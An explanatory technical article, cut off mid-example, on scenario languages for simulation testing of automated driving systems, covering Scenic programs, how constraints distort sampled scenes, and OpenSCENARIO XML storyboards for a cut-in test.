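# Scenario languages for controlled simulation tests of automated driving

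## What a scenario language controls and why testers use one

A scenario language is a programming language for describing traffic. A tester uses it to write a short program that specifies the vehicles, pedestrians, roads and weather a simulated car will encounter, and which of their properties stay fixed and which may vary between runs. A simulator then turns the program into test drives. Testers use these drives to examine automated driving systems, software that steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver.

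The software being tested, called the system under test, drives a simulated car called the Ego. *Terms and definitions*, from the industry standards body ASAM (Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems), describes the Ego as the vehicle "controlled by the system-under-test". A typical test is the cut-in, in which a car from the neighbouring lane moves into the Ego's lane just ahead of the Ego.

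### The simulated loop

Such a test runs as a closed loop. At each time step, the simulator works out where everything is and renders what the Ego's cameras and other sensors would pick up. The system under test takes in these readings and returns steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator moves the Ego accordingly and moves the other road users by their own rules (a car behind may slow because the Ego has slowed), and the next step starts from the new positions. Recorded video doesn't respond to the software's commands. If the software brakes during a replay, the next frame still shows what the camera recorded when nobody braked, so a replay can't show how an early mistake leads to a later one.

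Much of the research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced in *CARLA* (2017). A server, which runs on the Unreal game engine, computes the physics and renders the images. A client with a Python interface passes commands and sensor readings between the server and the driving software. Commands can drive the Ego, reset the world, change the weather or swap the sensors. The 2017 version had two small towns, with 2.9 km and 1.4 km of drivable road, and 18 combinations of weather and light. The most useful feature for a tester is probably that the client can read the exact position and outline of every moving object, so a run can be scored against what happened in the simulation rather than what the software perceived. According to CARLA's release list, ScenarioRunner, a tool for staging traffic situations, arrived in December 2018.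 A version on Unreal Engine 5.5 followed in December 2024, while the older line continued with release 0.9.16 in September 2025.

### Scenes, scenarios and three levels of detail

Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues defined the basic terms in 2015. A scene is the arrangement of all objects, with their properties, at one moment, and a scenario is the way a scene develops over time. Scenic, a language from the University of California, Berkeley, uses "scenario" more broadly. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines a scenario as a probability distribution over starting scenes and over the behaviour of the agents in them, so one scenario covers many possible drives.

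Every driving system has an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. The domain of a system designed for motorways includes another car cutting in on a dry motorway but not on a snow-covered farm track, so a crash on the track is weak evidence against the system.

In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) observed that ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, places conflicting demands on how detailed a scenario should be. Experts who look for hazards at the start of a project need scenarios in ordinary language so they can discuss them. Engineers who write technical requirements need ranges of physical values. A test bench needs one exact value for every parameter so that the run can be repeated. They therefore proposed three levels of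 detail, which most of the field has adopted.

A functional scenario is a description in words: "on a motorway, a car from the left lane moves into the Ego's lane just ahead of it." A logical scenario turns the words into parameters with ranges, optionally with probability distributions and with conditions that link one parameter to another. A concrete scenario picks a single value for each parameter. For the cut-in, the two numerical levels might look like this (all the numbers are illustrations):

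| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Ego's starting speed | 80–120 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Other car's speed | 60–110 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Gap when the lane change starts | 10–60 m | 20 m |
| Other car's sideways speed | 0.5–1.5 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Linking condition | other car slower than Ego | 80 is less than 100 |

In the concrete version, the Ego closes on the other car at 20 km/h, or about 5.6 metres per second. If neither car changes speed, the 20-metre gap closes in 3.6 seconds, roughly the time the other car takes to cross a 3.5-metre lane, so the Ego has to brake. With a starting gap of 50 metres, it has nine seconds and the test is easy. UN Regulation 157, the 2021 rules for automated lane-keeping systems, uses much the same quantities, as de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) explain in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*.

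Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* that the 2018 definition of a concrete scenario is ambiguous, because it could mean a set of starting conditions or a complete sequence of scenes. For testing, it has to mean the starting conditions together with rules for the other road users, because the sequence that follows depends on how the system under test drives. A concrete scenario becomes a test case once someone adds criteria for passing and failing, such as "no collision", in the usage that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from the standards.

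The industry has since added a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between the functional and the logical. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction* describes it as a formal, machine-readable statement of intent, such as "an aggressive cut-in by a large vehicle". It differs from a functional scenario only in being formal, which lets software work out suitable roads and numbers that test engineers would otherwise choose by judgment.

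### Why road mileage cannot do the job

The obvious alternative to all this is to drive the real car a long way and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report of 2016, worked out how long a way. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose an automated car has a probability *F* of a fatal failure in any one mile. The chance that it covers *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no worse than *F*, a developer needs that chance to fall to 5%, which gives

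*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F*.

With *F* set at the human rate, *n* is 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That case needs the fewest miles because it assumes a perfect record. Real cars will have fatal crashes, and the developer then has to estimate how often they occur. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 observed deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet. Showing that the car is 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. The required mileage rises as the car's performance gets closer to that of human drivers, and Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement.

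The estimates in years assume a fleet of 100 cars, which is now out of date. In 2016 that was more than any known fleet (Google had 55 cars, with some 1.3 million automated miles behind them). On the same assumptions, 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks and 11 billion in a little over five years, but putting that many cars on public roads is more or less the release that the test was supposed to justify. The argument is also much weaker for lesser harms. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Test mileage can therefore be useful for lesser harms, but it cannot establish a low death rate before release, and it is a slow way to find out whether a new version is an improvement. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt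 and Bause, 2026) traces a similar argument through the literature on testing under the name "approval trap".

Ordinary driving also contains very few of the dangerous situations that testers want to see. De Gelder and Op den Camp searched drone recordings of German motorways, treating each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the Ego, and found 2,992 cut-ins. In only 362 of these was the other car both clearly slower than the Ego and less than two seconds ahead of it, and nothing in the recordings came near a collision. To get any failures, they had to simulate the recorded manoeuvres and shorten the gap, down to 0.2 seconds.

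In scenario-based testing, testers choose a situation and vary it deliberately. These tests do not replace undriven road miles one for one. Testers can use a crash rate in simulation to estimate the crash rate on the road only if the simulator is realistic and they know how often each situation occurs. Kalra and Paddock warn that even with such methods, some uncertainty about safety will remain.

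### Between placing cars by hand and scattering them at random

Testers can script simulations without a special language. CARLA's Python interface is enough to put a car at a chosen spot and tell it when to change lanes. *CARJAN* (2025), which promotes its own visual tool for building CARLA scenes, calls this kind of scripting static, code-intensive and error-prone, and adds that a small mistake can stop the simulator without a clear error message. A more serious problem would remain even with better tools, because a script with every car placed by hand describes only one concrete scenario. Ten values for each of the four numbers in the table above give 10,000 concrete scenarios. A loop can generate them all, but the tester also needs code that keeps cars on the road, points them the right way, stops them overlapping and discards the cases where the other car is faster than the Ego. Writing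 that code amounts to building a good part of a scenario language that handles only this one type of scenario.

Full randomness has the opposite problem. Fremont and colleagues consider choosing uniformly at random among all possible arrangements of 12 cars. The result would be unrealistic, with cars facing sideways or backward, or even physically impossible, with cars inside one another. Almost none of the arrangements would resemble a traffic jam, let alone a cut-in.

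Scenic lets a tester describe a scene precisely or loosely. A program can specify "a car at 1.2 m × 4 m", which is a single fixed case, or a car *near* that point, which adds some noise. It can also specify "a badly-parked car", which has structure but no fixed position, or simply "a car on the road". By default, a car stands on a road and faces along it, so the tester writes only what matters for the test. A program of about 20 lines can generate varied scenes of bumper-to-bumper traffic. The tester can also add constraints, such as requiring the other car to be slower than the Ego, and the tool discards or avoids scenes that break them.

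### Two features that always come together

Control over the scene also helps testers find out what a learned system responds to, and for such systems this may be the more important use. Much driving software now contains neural networks that engineers train on examples or rewards, and nobody writes down the rule by which such a network brakes. Suppose every car that cut in during training had its indicator flashing, and the trained network brakes at every cut-in. It may be responding to the shrinking gap or to the flashing light. More traffic of the same kind cannot show which, because both explanations predict the same braking in every run.

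Testers can tell the explanations apart only when a car cuts in without indicating or indicates without cutting in. If the automated driver relies on the indicator, an unsignalled cut-in may end in a crash even after thousands of successful runs. Such cases are rare on real roads and don't occur on demand. In a scenario program, the tester can create them by setting the indicator independently of the lane change.

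CARLA's first experiments partly followed this design. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their driving agents in one town and one set of weather conditions, then tested them in every combination of old and new town with old and new weather, so that they could distinguish trouble with unfamiliar streets from trouble with unfamiliar weather. Fremont and colleagues propose the same approach for debugging, in which the tester rebuilds a failure as a program, holds some features of the scene fixed, and varies others until the cause is clear. Whatever the language, the tester still has to suspect a feature, such as the indicator, before the program can vary it.

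### The main languages

The history in Neurohr and colleagues starts with mathematical logics for traffic and ends with industrial standards. The languages that matter most are these:

- Traffic Sequence Charts, which Werner Damm and colleagues introduced in 2017, are a visual notation with a formal logic underneath.
- Scenic appeared as a Berkeley technical report in April 2018 and at a programming-languages conference in 2019; the 2020 version added behaviour over time.
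- M-SDL, the Measurable Scenario Description Language, came from the company Foretellix at around the same time as Scenic and describes mostly what should happen, leaving the how to a tool.
- GeoScenario, whose documentation Queiroz, Berger and Czarnecki last updated in March 2026, is an XML format that builds on OpenStreetMap.
- OpenSCENARIO XML, which grew out of European research projects before ASAM took it over, is a file format for precise, predictable manoeuvres, and ASAM (2026) released version 1.4.0 in May 2026.
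- OpenSCENARIO DSL began as OpenSCENARIO 2.0.0, which ASAM released in July 2022, and is now a separate programming language for large-scale testing, at version 2.2.0 since March 2026.

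## Writing a scenario as a probability distribution in Scenic

Scenic looks like Python with extra syntax for geometry, probability and time. When a tester writes `v = Range(10, 20)`, Scenic draws a value for `v` uniformly between 10 and 20 each time it generates a scene. *VAST* (2026), which describes a toolchain for testing the driving software Autoware, explains that it uses Scenic rather than the OpenSCENARIO standards because distributions and constraints are core features of Scenic.

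The cut-in takes about 30 lines in Scenic 3, the current major version. All the numbers in the program are illustrative values for a road slower than a motorway.

### The road, the weather and the random numbers

```
param map = localPath('Town04.xodr')
param carla_map = 'Town04'
model scenic.simulators.carla.model
param weather = Discrete({'ClearNoon': 3, 'HardRainNoon': 1})
```

The first two lines name a road map and the matching CARLA town. The third loads a world model, a library that defines everything specific to one simulator, including what a `Car` is, where the roads are, and which actions a car can take. Scenic itself defines only general geometry. A tester who uses the generic driving model instead can run the same program in several simulators and choose between them on the command line.

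A `param` line sets a global parameter. Scenic's *Statements Reference* explains that these parameters have no meaning inside the language, but Scenic includes their values in the scene for the simulator to read. Here, three scenes in four have clear weather and the rest have heavy rain. The command-line option `--param weather HardRainNoon` makes it rain in every scene, so a tester can hold the weather fixed and vary something else without changing the program.

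```
v = Range(10, 20)        # Ego's cruising speed, m/s
gap = Range(10, 50)      # distance at which the other car cuts in, m
closing = Range(2, 6)    # how much slower the other car drives, m/s
param ego_speed = v, cut_in_gap = gap
```

Besides `Range`, Scenic has `Uniform` for an equally weighted choice from a list, `Discrete` for a weighted choice, and normal distributions with or without cut-off points. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark built on Scenic, uses ranges in the same way for the Ego's target speed and braking force.

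Within one scene, a random variable keeps its value wherever it appears. Fremont and colleagues give the example of drawing `x` between 0 and 1 and forming the pair `(x, x)`, which always lies on the diagonal of the square. So if the tester used `v` as the speed of both cars, they would always drive equally fast. `resample(v)` draws a second, independent value. The program above instead draws the difference in speed, which guarantees that the other car is slower than the Ego.

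### What the cars do

```
behavior StandInDriver(speed):
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=speed)
    interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Car) < 12:
        take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(1)

behavior CutIn(speed, trigger):
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=speed)
    interrupt when (distance from self to ego) < trigger:
        abort
    do LaneChangeBehavior(self.laneSection.slowerLane,
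                          target_speed=speed)
    do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=speed)
```

A behaviour is a function that runs alongside the simulation and issues actions, such as a throttle setting, at each time step. Scenic includes behaviours for common manoeuvres. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of language models that write Scenic code, lists lane following and lane changing among them. `StandInDriver` is just a placeholder for the system under test while the tester tries out the program.

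The `try`/`interrupt` construction lets a user add a complication to an existing behaviour without rewriting it. At the start of every time step, Scenic checks the condition after `interrupt when`. If the condition holds, Scenic pauses the main behaviour, runs the interrupt's code and then resumes the main behaviour where it left off. This suits the stand-in driver, which brakes for one time step, checks the distance again and continues along the lane once the road is clear.

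In the cut-in, resuming the `try` block after the lane change would make the car try to change lanes a second time, because the distance to the Ego would still be below the trigger and the interrupt would fire again. The `abort` statement prevents this by ending the whole `try` block, after which the program moves on to the lane change. Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* gives the shorthand `do ... until` for this common case.

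Scenic draws random values in the main program before the simulation starts, but it draws those inside a behaviour when execution reaches them. A braking strength drawn inside a loop therefore changes at every time step. Values drawn inside a behaviour are not part of the starting scene, so a tester who wants to relate them to the outcome later has to record them during the run.

### Where the cars start

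```
sections = [s for s in network.laneSections
            if s._fasterLane is not None]
start = Uniform(*sections)
ego = new Car on start.centerline, with behavior StandInDriver(v)
spot = new OrientedPoint following roadDirection from ego for Range(60, 80)
other = new Car left of spot by 2.5,
    with behavior CutIn(v - closing, gap)
```

The program picks a stretch of lane that has a faster lane beside it. On a map with right-hand traffic, the faster lane is the left one. The program puts the Ego on the centre line of the chosen stretch, marks a spot 60 to 80 metres further along the road, following any bends, and places the other car to the left of that spot.

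Phrases such as `on`, `left of` and `with` are specifiers, which compute some of an object's properties, often from others. `left of spot by 2.5` puts the car's right side 2.5 metres to the left of the spot, so the position of its centre depends on its width, which may depend on the car model that Scenic has randomly chosen. In an ordinary programming language, the tester would have to calculate these properties in the right order. Scenic accepts specifiers in any order and finds a workable order for the calculations itself.

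According to Fremont and colleagues, Scenic collects the properties that the specifiers set and fills in the rest from the class's default values. It then builds a graph of how the properties depend on each other and evaluates each one after those it depends on. If the dependencies form a loop, Scenic reports an error. For example, placing a car `left of` a bare point and `facing roadDirection` causes this error, because the car's position depends on its heading, and its heading depends on the road's direction at that position. The cut-in avoids the loop because `spot` is an `OrientedPoint`, which has its own direction.

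Distances are easy to get wrong. Here they are measured between the cars' centres, so a 10-metre gap leaves about 5.5 metres of clear road between two cars 4.5 metres long. In CARLA's guide to Scenic, the text puts a car's starting position 30 to 50 metres behind an obstacle, but the accompanying code puts it 50 to 60 metres behind.

### What every run must satisfy

```
require other.laneGroup is ego.laneGroup
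require[0.5] closing > 5
require always (distance from other to intersection) > 20
require eventually (other.lane is ego.lane)
terminate after 30 seconds
```

A `require` line is a constraint. The first one here discards scenes in which the road ends or divides before the other car's starting point. Scenic checks it only at the start because it has no temporal operator, such as `always` or `eventually`. A `require always` condition must hold at every time step, and a `require eventually` condition must hold at one or more. Scenic also automatically requires that objects do not overlap and that they lie within the permitted area.

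The second line is a soft requirement, which must hold in at least the stated share of scenes. The tester wants at least half of the scenes to have a closing speed above 5 m/s, but only one draw in four does. According to Scenic's *Scene Generation*, the tool first decides at random whether to enforce the requirement, here with a probability of one half, and keeps to that decision until a scene passes. The requirement therefore holds in the half of scenes where it is enforced and in a quarter of the rest, which makes 62.5% in all. If the tool decided afresh after each rejected draw, the share would be only 40%, because draws would pass more often when the requirement was not enforced.

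`require` filters runs, though testers can easily mistake it for a pass criterion. When a run breaks a `require always` condition, Scenic discards the run and starts another. A tester who writes `require always (distance from other to ego) > 5`, meaning that the Ego should keep its distance, will discard every crash and see none in the results. Pass and fail criteria belong elsewhere, for instance in VerifAI, a companion tool that searches for violations.

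The `require eventually` line above has a milder form of the same fault. It keeps only the runs in which both cars are in the same lane at some point. A cautious driving system may never come close enough to trigger the cut-in, and the line then discards those uneventful runs. Two driving systems tested with this program would then face different selections of scenes, so their crash rates would not be comparable. It is safer to replace the line with `record (other.lane is ego.lane) as same_lane`, which stores whether the cars share a lane at each time step and leaves the run in the sample.

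### Adding noise and combining scenarios

The statement `mutate other` adds random noise to the other car's position and direction after Scenic has drawn the rest of the scene and before it checks the constraints. The noise is Gaussian, with default standard deviations of 1 metre and 5 degrees, and `mutate other by 2` doubles both. Mutation is most useful when the tester has one exact scene, perhaps from a recorded failure, and wants close variations on it. Fremont and colleagues used it this way on a street scene that a car detector had misread.

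The default noise, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, is too large for lane driving. In a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so the noise pushes it over a line in about four scenes out of ten. The built-in constraints do not prevent this, because the car is still on the road. `mutate other by 0.2` would be more sensible.

A tester can also wrap the cut-in in a `scenario` block, give it arguments, and use it as a part of something larger. A `compose` block says how the parts fit together:

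```
compose:
    do CutInEvent(gap=30) for 20 seconds
    do choose {CutInEvent: 2, ParkedCarPullsOut: 1}
```

Two scenarios on the same `do` line, separated by a comma, run at the same time. Scenarios on separate lines run one after the other. `do choose` picks one scenario at random, here with cut-ins twice as likely as parked cars. Each scenario may have preconditions, such as a hard shoulder for the parked car, and Scenic chooses only among scenarios whose preconditions are met, so every event on a road without a shoulder is a cut-in. Over a whole map, the share of cut-ins will exceed two thirds, and event type will correlate with road type. A tester who then finds more crashes on roads without shoulders can't tell whether the roads or the cut-ins caused them.

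### What Scenic 3 changed

Scenic 2 modeled objects as rectangles on a flat map. That was usually good enough for cars, but it ruled out some ordinary scenes, such as a robot vacuum cleaner under a table, because the overlapping rectangles counted as a collision. In *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) gave objects exact three-dimensional shapes. They tested a vacuum cleaner's standard controller in simulated rooms with furniture and up to 16 toys, running 25 simulations for each number of toys. The robot had to clean a third of the room within five minutes. With 16 toys, it failed in 11 of the 25 runs (44%).

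For driving tests, the change to visibility probably matters more. Scenic 2 counted an object as visible if it lay within the viewer's range and angle of view, even if a building stood in between. Scenic 3 traces rays from the viewer to the object, so it detects when something is hidden. Vin and colleagues used this to generate scenes at a junction in which buildings hide a crossing car until it is less than 75 metres away. Scenic 2 would have labelled the hidden car as visible, a serious error if the labels are used to train or test a perception system.

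That example also needs `until`, which Scenic 2 did not allow in constraints. Scenic 3 accepts any formula of linear temporal logic, a notation for describing the order of events with the operators `always`, `eventually`, `next` and `until`. A condition such as "cars A and B enter the junction after car C" required an eight-line monitor (a small program that watches the simulation) in Scenic 2, but requires only one statement in Scenic 3.

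Testers need to take care when moving Scenic 2 programs to Scenic 3. Some changes cause an error message, such as the new rule that every object needs the word `new`. Others change what the program does without causing one. Scenic 3 no longer requires every object to be visible from the Ego at the start, so the same scenario can now include cars that the Ego cannot see. Monitors used to apply automatically but now do nothing until a `require monitor` statement turns them on.

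### What a program means

Formally, each output of a Scenic program consists of a starting scene and a policy. The scene gives every object's properties and every global parameter. The policy is a function, possibly with random choices, that takes the history of scenes and returns the agents' actions for the next time step. The program defines a probability distribution over such pairs.

The output doesn't include the cars' paths, because Scenic doesn't contain the laws of motion. The simulator computes what a given throttle setting does on a wet road, and in a real test the driving software determines how the Ego responds. Each pair is therefore a concrete scenario in the sense that testing requires.

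Scenic's *Execution of Dynamic Scenarios* describes how the policy runs. Each behaviour runs like an ordinary function until it takes an action or waits. It then pauses while the simulator advances one time step, and resumes where it stopped. Scenic checks all constraints before it checks whether the scenario should end, so it rejects a run that reaches its end and breaks a constraint in the same time step.

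Constraints change the distribution in a precise way. Write *p*(*s*) for the probability density of a starting scene *s* before any constraint applies, and *R* for the set of scenes that satisfy all the hard constraints. The program then stands for

*p*(*s* | *R*) = *p*(*s*) / P(*R*) if *s* is in *R*, and 0 otherwise.

Conditioning keeps the permitted scenes' relative probabilities the same and divides by P(*R*), the probability that a draw passes, so that the total is one again.

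Outside behaviours, Scenic does not allow an `if` or a loop to depend on a random value. The `if` in the cut-in program is allowed because it searches the lanes of a fixed map. Fremont and colleagues accepted the restriction because it leaves the structure of a scene visible before sampling starts, which their sampling methods use.

### How Scenic finds a valid scene

Scenic generates scenes by rejection sampling. It draws all the random values, checks the constraints, and starts again if any constraint fails. The method is simple and gives exactly the distribution in the formula above, but it can be slow if few draws pass. Before sampling, Scenic prunes starting positions that it can prove impossible. Fremont and colleagues describe four kinds of pruning.

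- **Containment.** A car must lie entirely on the road. If its centre is at least 0.9 metres from its nearest side, the centre can't be within 0.9 metres of the road's edge, so Scenic trims a strip of that width from the area it samples.
- **Orientation.** Suppose two cars must face each other at a distance of at most *M* metres. For each piece of road, Scenic finds the other pieces that run in a suitable direction, widens them by *M*, and keeps only the part of the first piece that falls inside.
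- **Size.** Three cars side by side don't fit on a single-lane street. Where a piece of road is too narrow for the whole arrangement, Scenic keeps only the parts within *M* metres of another piece, where the remaining cars could stand.
- **Reachability.** If a car must reach a junction within *T* seconds and cannot exceed a speed *S*, it has to start within *S* × *T* metres of the junction. At 20 m/s and 10 seconds, that is 200 metres.

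Because pruning removes only scenes that would have failed anyway, it saves time without changing the distribution. In experiments by Fremont and colleagues, every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred draws and produced a scene within a few seconds. Pruning could cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more. Checks now take more computation because they use exact shapes, but Vin and colleagues report that quick tests for the easy cases speed up sampling by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

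These figures are for starting scenes. Rejecting a scene that breaks a spatial constraint takes a fraction of a second, but Scenic can detect that a run has broken a `require always` condition only by simulating it, so that simulation time is wasted. None of the four kinds of pruning helps with a purely numerical condition, such as a required relationship between speed and gap.

If a fraction *q* of draws satisfies the constraints, Scenic needs 1/*q* draws on average to produce a scene. By default, it stops after 2,000 draws. If one draw in 1,000 satisfies the constraints, about 14% of attempts would reach that limit, and if the constraints are impossible to satisfy, every attempt does. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) replaces rejection with a constraint solver to find valid scenes directly, which should be much faster when they are rare.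 But a solver is designed to find some valid scene, so a tester who needs scenes in the right proportions has to set those proportions another way.

### How a constraint distorts the sample

The most common trap in Scenic follows directly from conditioning. Suppose the tester adds a constraint to keep the cut-in fair: the other car must start its lane change at least two seconds ahead of the Ego. At a speed of *v* metres per second, two seconds is 2*v* metres, so the line reads

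```
require gap > 2 * v
```

As before, the program draws *v* uniformly from 10 to 20 m/s and the gap *g* uniformly from 10 to 50 metres, independently of each other. In the accepted scenes, speed is no longer uniformly distributed, and speed and gap are no longer independent.

At a given speed, a draw passes if the gap lies between 2*v* and 50, which has a probability of (50 − 2*v*) / 40. That is 75% at 10 m/s and 25% at 20 m/s. Averaged over all speeds, it is 50%, so Scenic rejects half of the draws, and it rejects far more of the fast ones. Among the accepted scenes, the density of *v* is no longer a constant 1/10. It is

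*f*(*v*) = (1/10) × (50 − 2*v*)/40 ÷ (1/2) = (50 − 2*v*) / 200,

and the mean speed is the integral of *v* × *f*(*v*) from 10 to 20, which comes to 14.17 m/s instead of 15. The mean gap rises from 30 metres to 39.2.

The correlation takes one more step. At a given speed, the accepted gaps are spread evenly between 2*v* and 50, so their average is 25 + *v*. Each extra metre per second of speed adds a metre to the average gap, and this means that the covariance of *v* and *g* equals the variance of *v*. The variances among accepted scenes are 7.64 for speed and 49.3 for the gap, so

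correlation = 7.64 / √(7.64 × 49.3) ≈ 0.39.

| | Before the constraint | Accepted scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of draws | 100% | 50% |
| Mean speed | 15 m/s | 14.2 m/s |
| Mean gap | 30 m | 39.2 m |
| Correlation of speed and gap | 0 | 0.39 |

A correlation of 0.39 can badly mislead a tester. For example, driving software might brake hard whenever a car cuts in less than 40 metres ahead, whatever the speed. At 10 m/s, the accepted gaps run from 20 to 50 metres, so the software brakes hard in two thirds of the runs. At 20 m/s, they run from 40 to 50 metres, so it never brakes hard. On a chart of hard braking against speed, speed would appear to have a strong effect, even though the software doesn't use it.

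One remedy is to draw the time gap itself and calculate the distance from it:

```
time_gap = Range(2, 4)
gap = time_gap * v
```

Every draw now satisfies the two-second rule, so Scenic rejects none for breaking it. Speeds are evenly spread again, and speed and time gap are independent. The distances now reach 80 metres, so the other car has to start further away. But speed and distance are more closely linked than before, with a correlation of about 0.70. This remedy works if the software responds to time gaps, but would make things worse for the imaginary software that responds to distance.

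The two-second rule forbids short distances at high speeds, so speed and distance can't be independent if short distances are allowed at low speeds. A tester who needs them to be independent has to use only distances permitted at every speed, here 40 to 50 metres, which excludes the hardest cases. The choice depends on which quantity the tester suspects the software of using, and it's better to make it before the test than to leave it to a `require` line.

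The other remedy is to check the sample. The program stores `ego_speed` and `cut_in_gap` as global parameters, so every accepted scene contains both. The tester can generate 1,000 scenes without starting the simulator, calculate the means and the correlation, and compare them with what they would expect from reading the program. With that many scenes, the estimated correlation will usually be within about 0.05 of the true value. Scenic also returns the number of draws each scene took, which should average about two if the two-second rule is the only constraint. A much higher number suggests that the constraints are rejecting more draws than the tester intended.

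The check is worth making even when the tester has written no numerical constraint, because Scenic's built-in constraints have the same effect. If a program places vans and small cars at random on narrow streets, the vans will overlap something or stick out over the kerb more often than the cars. The accepted scenes will contain fewer vans than the program appears to specify, and those vans will tend to be on the wider roads.

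## Writing a scenario in the OpenSCENARIO standards

Scenic was developed at a university, and each simulator needs its own interface to run Scenic programs. Companies that exchange scenarios with suppliers, test laboratories and regulators want a format that many tools already read. ASAM's OpenSCENARIO serves this purpose and comes in two forms. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two have little in common apart from the name. In OpenSCENARIO XML, the scenario's author lists actions and the conditions that start them. In OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language), the author describes the traffic situation and leaves much of the execution to a tool.

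### Why there are two standards

The XML format came before the DSL. Its revision history in ASAM's *Introduction* begins with version 0.9.1 in September 2018 and records the transfer to ASAM with version 1.0.0 in March 2020. The XML format can express concrete and logical scenarios but not abstract ones, while the DSL can express all three. When ASAM (2022) released the first version of the DSL, it planned to merge the two by the end of 2024 into one standard based on the DSL, probably without an XML format. The merger didn't happen, and ASAM now encourages the two projects to stay aligned but doesn't require it.

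Some published dates for OpenSCENARIO versions are wrong or inconsistent. *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) puts version 2.0 in July 2020, but ASAM's release page gives 20 July 2022. ASAM dates XML 1.4.0 to 8 May 2026 in the specification but to 19 May on the product page.

### The cut-in as an XML storyboard

An XML scenario is a storyboard, which sets the starting state of every road user and contains a hierarchy of elements. ASAM's *7.2 Storyboard and entities* explains the hierarchy through the questions of who does what, and when:

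- A **story** groups acts, which helps to organise large scenarios.
- An **act** determines when a part of the story starts and stops.
- A **maneuver group** names the road users who take part.
- A **maneuver** groups the events that make up what they do.
- An **event** joins one or more actions to the trigger that starts them.
- An **action** is a single change, such as a lane change or a new traffic signal.

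In the cut-in, the other car starts ahead of the Ego in the left lane and drives more slowly. The event below moves it into the Ego's lane once the gap is small enough:

```
<Event name="CutIn" priority="parallel" maximumExecutionCount="1">
  <Action name="ChangeLane">
    <PrivateAction><LateralAction><LaneChangeAction>
      <LaneChangeActionDynamics dynamicsShape="sinusoidal"
          dynamicsDimension="time" value="3.5"/>
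      <LaneChangeTarget>
        <RelativeTargetLane entityRef="Ego" value="0"/>
      </LaneChangeTarget>
    </LaneChangeAction></LateralAction></PrivateAction>
  </Action>
  <StartTrigger><ConditionGroup>
    <Condition name="GapReached" delay="0" conditionEdge="rising">
      <ByEntityCondition>
        <TriggeringEntities triggeringEntitiesRule="any">
          <EntityRef entityRef="Other"/>
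        </TriggeringEntities>
        <EntityCondition>
          <RelativeDistanceCondition entityRef="Ego" value="$gap"
              relativeDistanceType="longitudinal"
              freespace="true" rule="lessThan"/>
        </EntityCondition>
      </ByEntityCondition>
    </Condition>
  </ConditionGroup></StartTrigger>
</Event>
```

The lane change takes 3.5 seconds, an example value, and ends in the Ego's lane. With `freespace="true"`, the simulator measures the distance between the cars' outlines, so a gap of 10 metres means 10 metres of clear road. The Scenic program measured between the cars' centres, so a tester who copies values from one language to the other has to correct for the difference.

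A trigger consists of one or more groups of conditions, and it fires when every condition in at least one group is true. According to ASAM's *7.6 Conditions and triggers*, a `rising` condition becomes true only when its expression changes from false to true, and it is always false at the first check. Suppose the other car starts 45 metres ahead and the tester sets the gap to 50. The distance is below 50 metres from the start, so the trigger never fires and the other car stays in its lane. The run ends without a collision, and a script that checks only for collisions counts it as a pass. Setting `conditionEdge="none"` avoids the problem.

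Storyboard elements can all run in parallel, and only triggers put them in sequence. To make the other car brake after the lane change, the scenario needs a second event, with a trigger that starts it once the first has finished. The `priority` setting determines what happens if events overlap. According to ASAM's *7.3 ManeuverGroups, Events and Maneuvers*, an event marked `override` stops all the others in its maneuver. If a braking event with that setting started halfway through the lane change, it would end the lane change. The default controller would then hold the car's sideways position, leaving it astride the line. With `parallel`, the car would brake and change lanes at the same time.

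In ASAM's *11.1 Cut-in*, the Ego drives at 100 km/h, 84 metres behind another vehicle at the same speed. A faster car approaches in the left lane at 110 km/h from 100 metres behind the Ego, passes it and cuts in when it is 20 metres ahead. The faster car takes about 43 seconds to reach that point. If it keeps its speed after cutting in, the gap to the Ego widens, so the example is a weak test of braking, though it is useful for learning the format.

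The XML standard does not include vehicle dynamics, models of driver behavior, or a way to specify whether a run passes or fails, all of which a complete test needs. An author can set heavy rain, but the simulator determines how the rain affects the cameras and the road.

### Turning one file into many runs

Every parameter in an XML scenario, such as `$gap`, must have a default value, so the file on its own is always a single concrete scenario. To vary the parameters, the tester writes a second file, a parameter value distribution, that refers to the first:

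```
<ParameterValueDistribution>
  <ScenarioFile filepath="CutIn.xosc"/>
  <Deterministic>
    <DeterministicSingleParameterDistribution parameterName="gap">
      <DistributionRange stepWidth="10">
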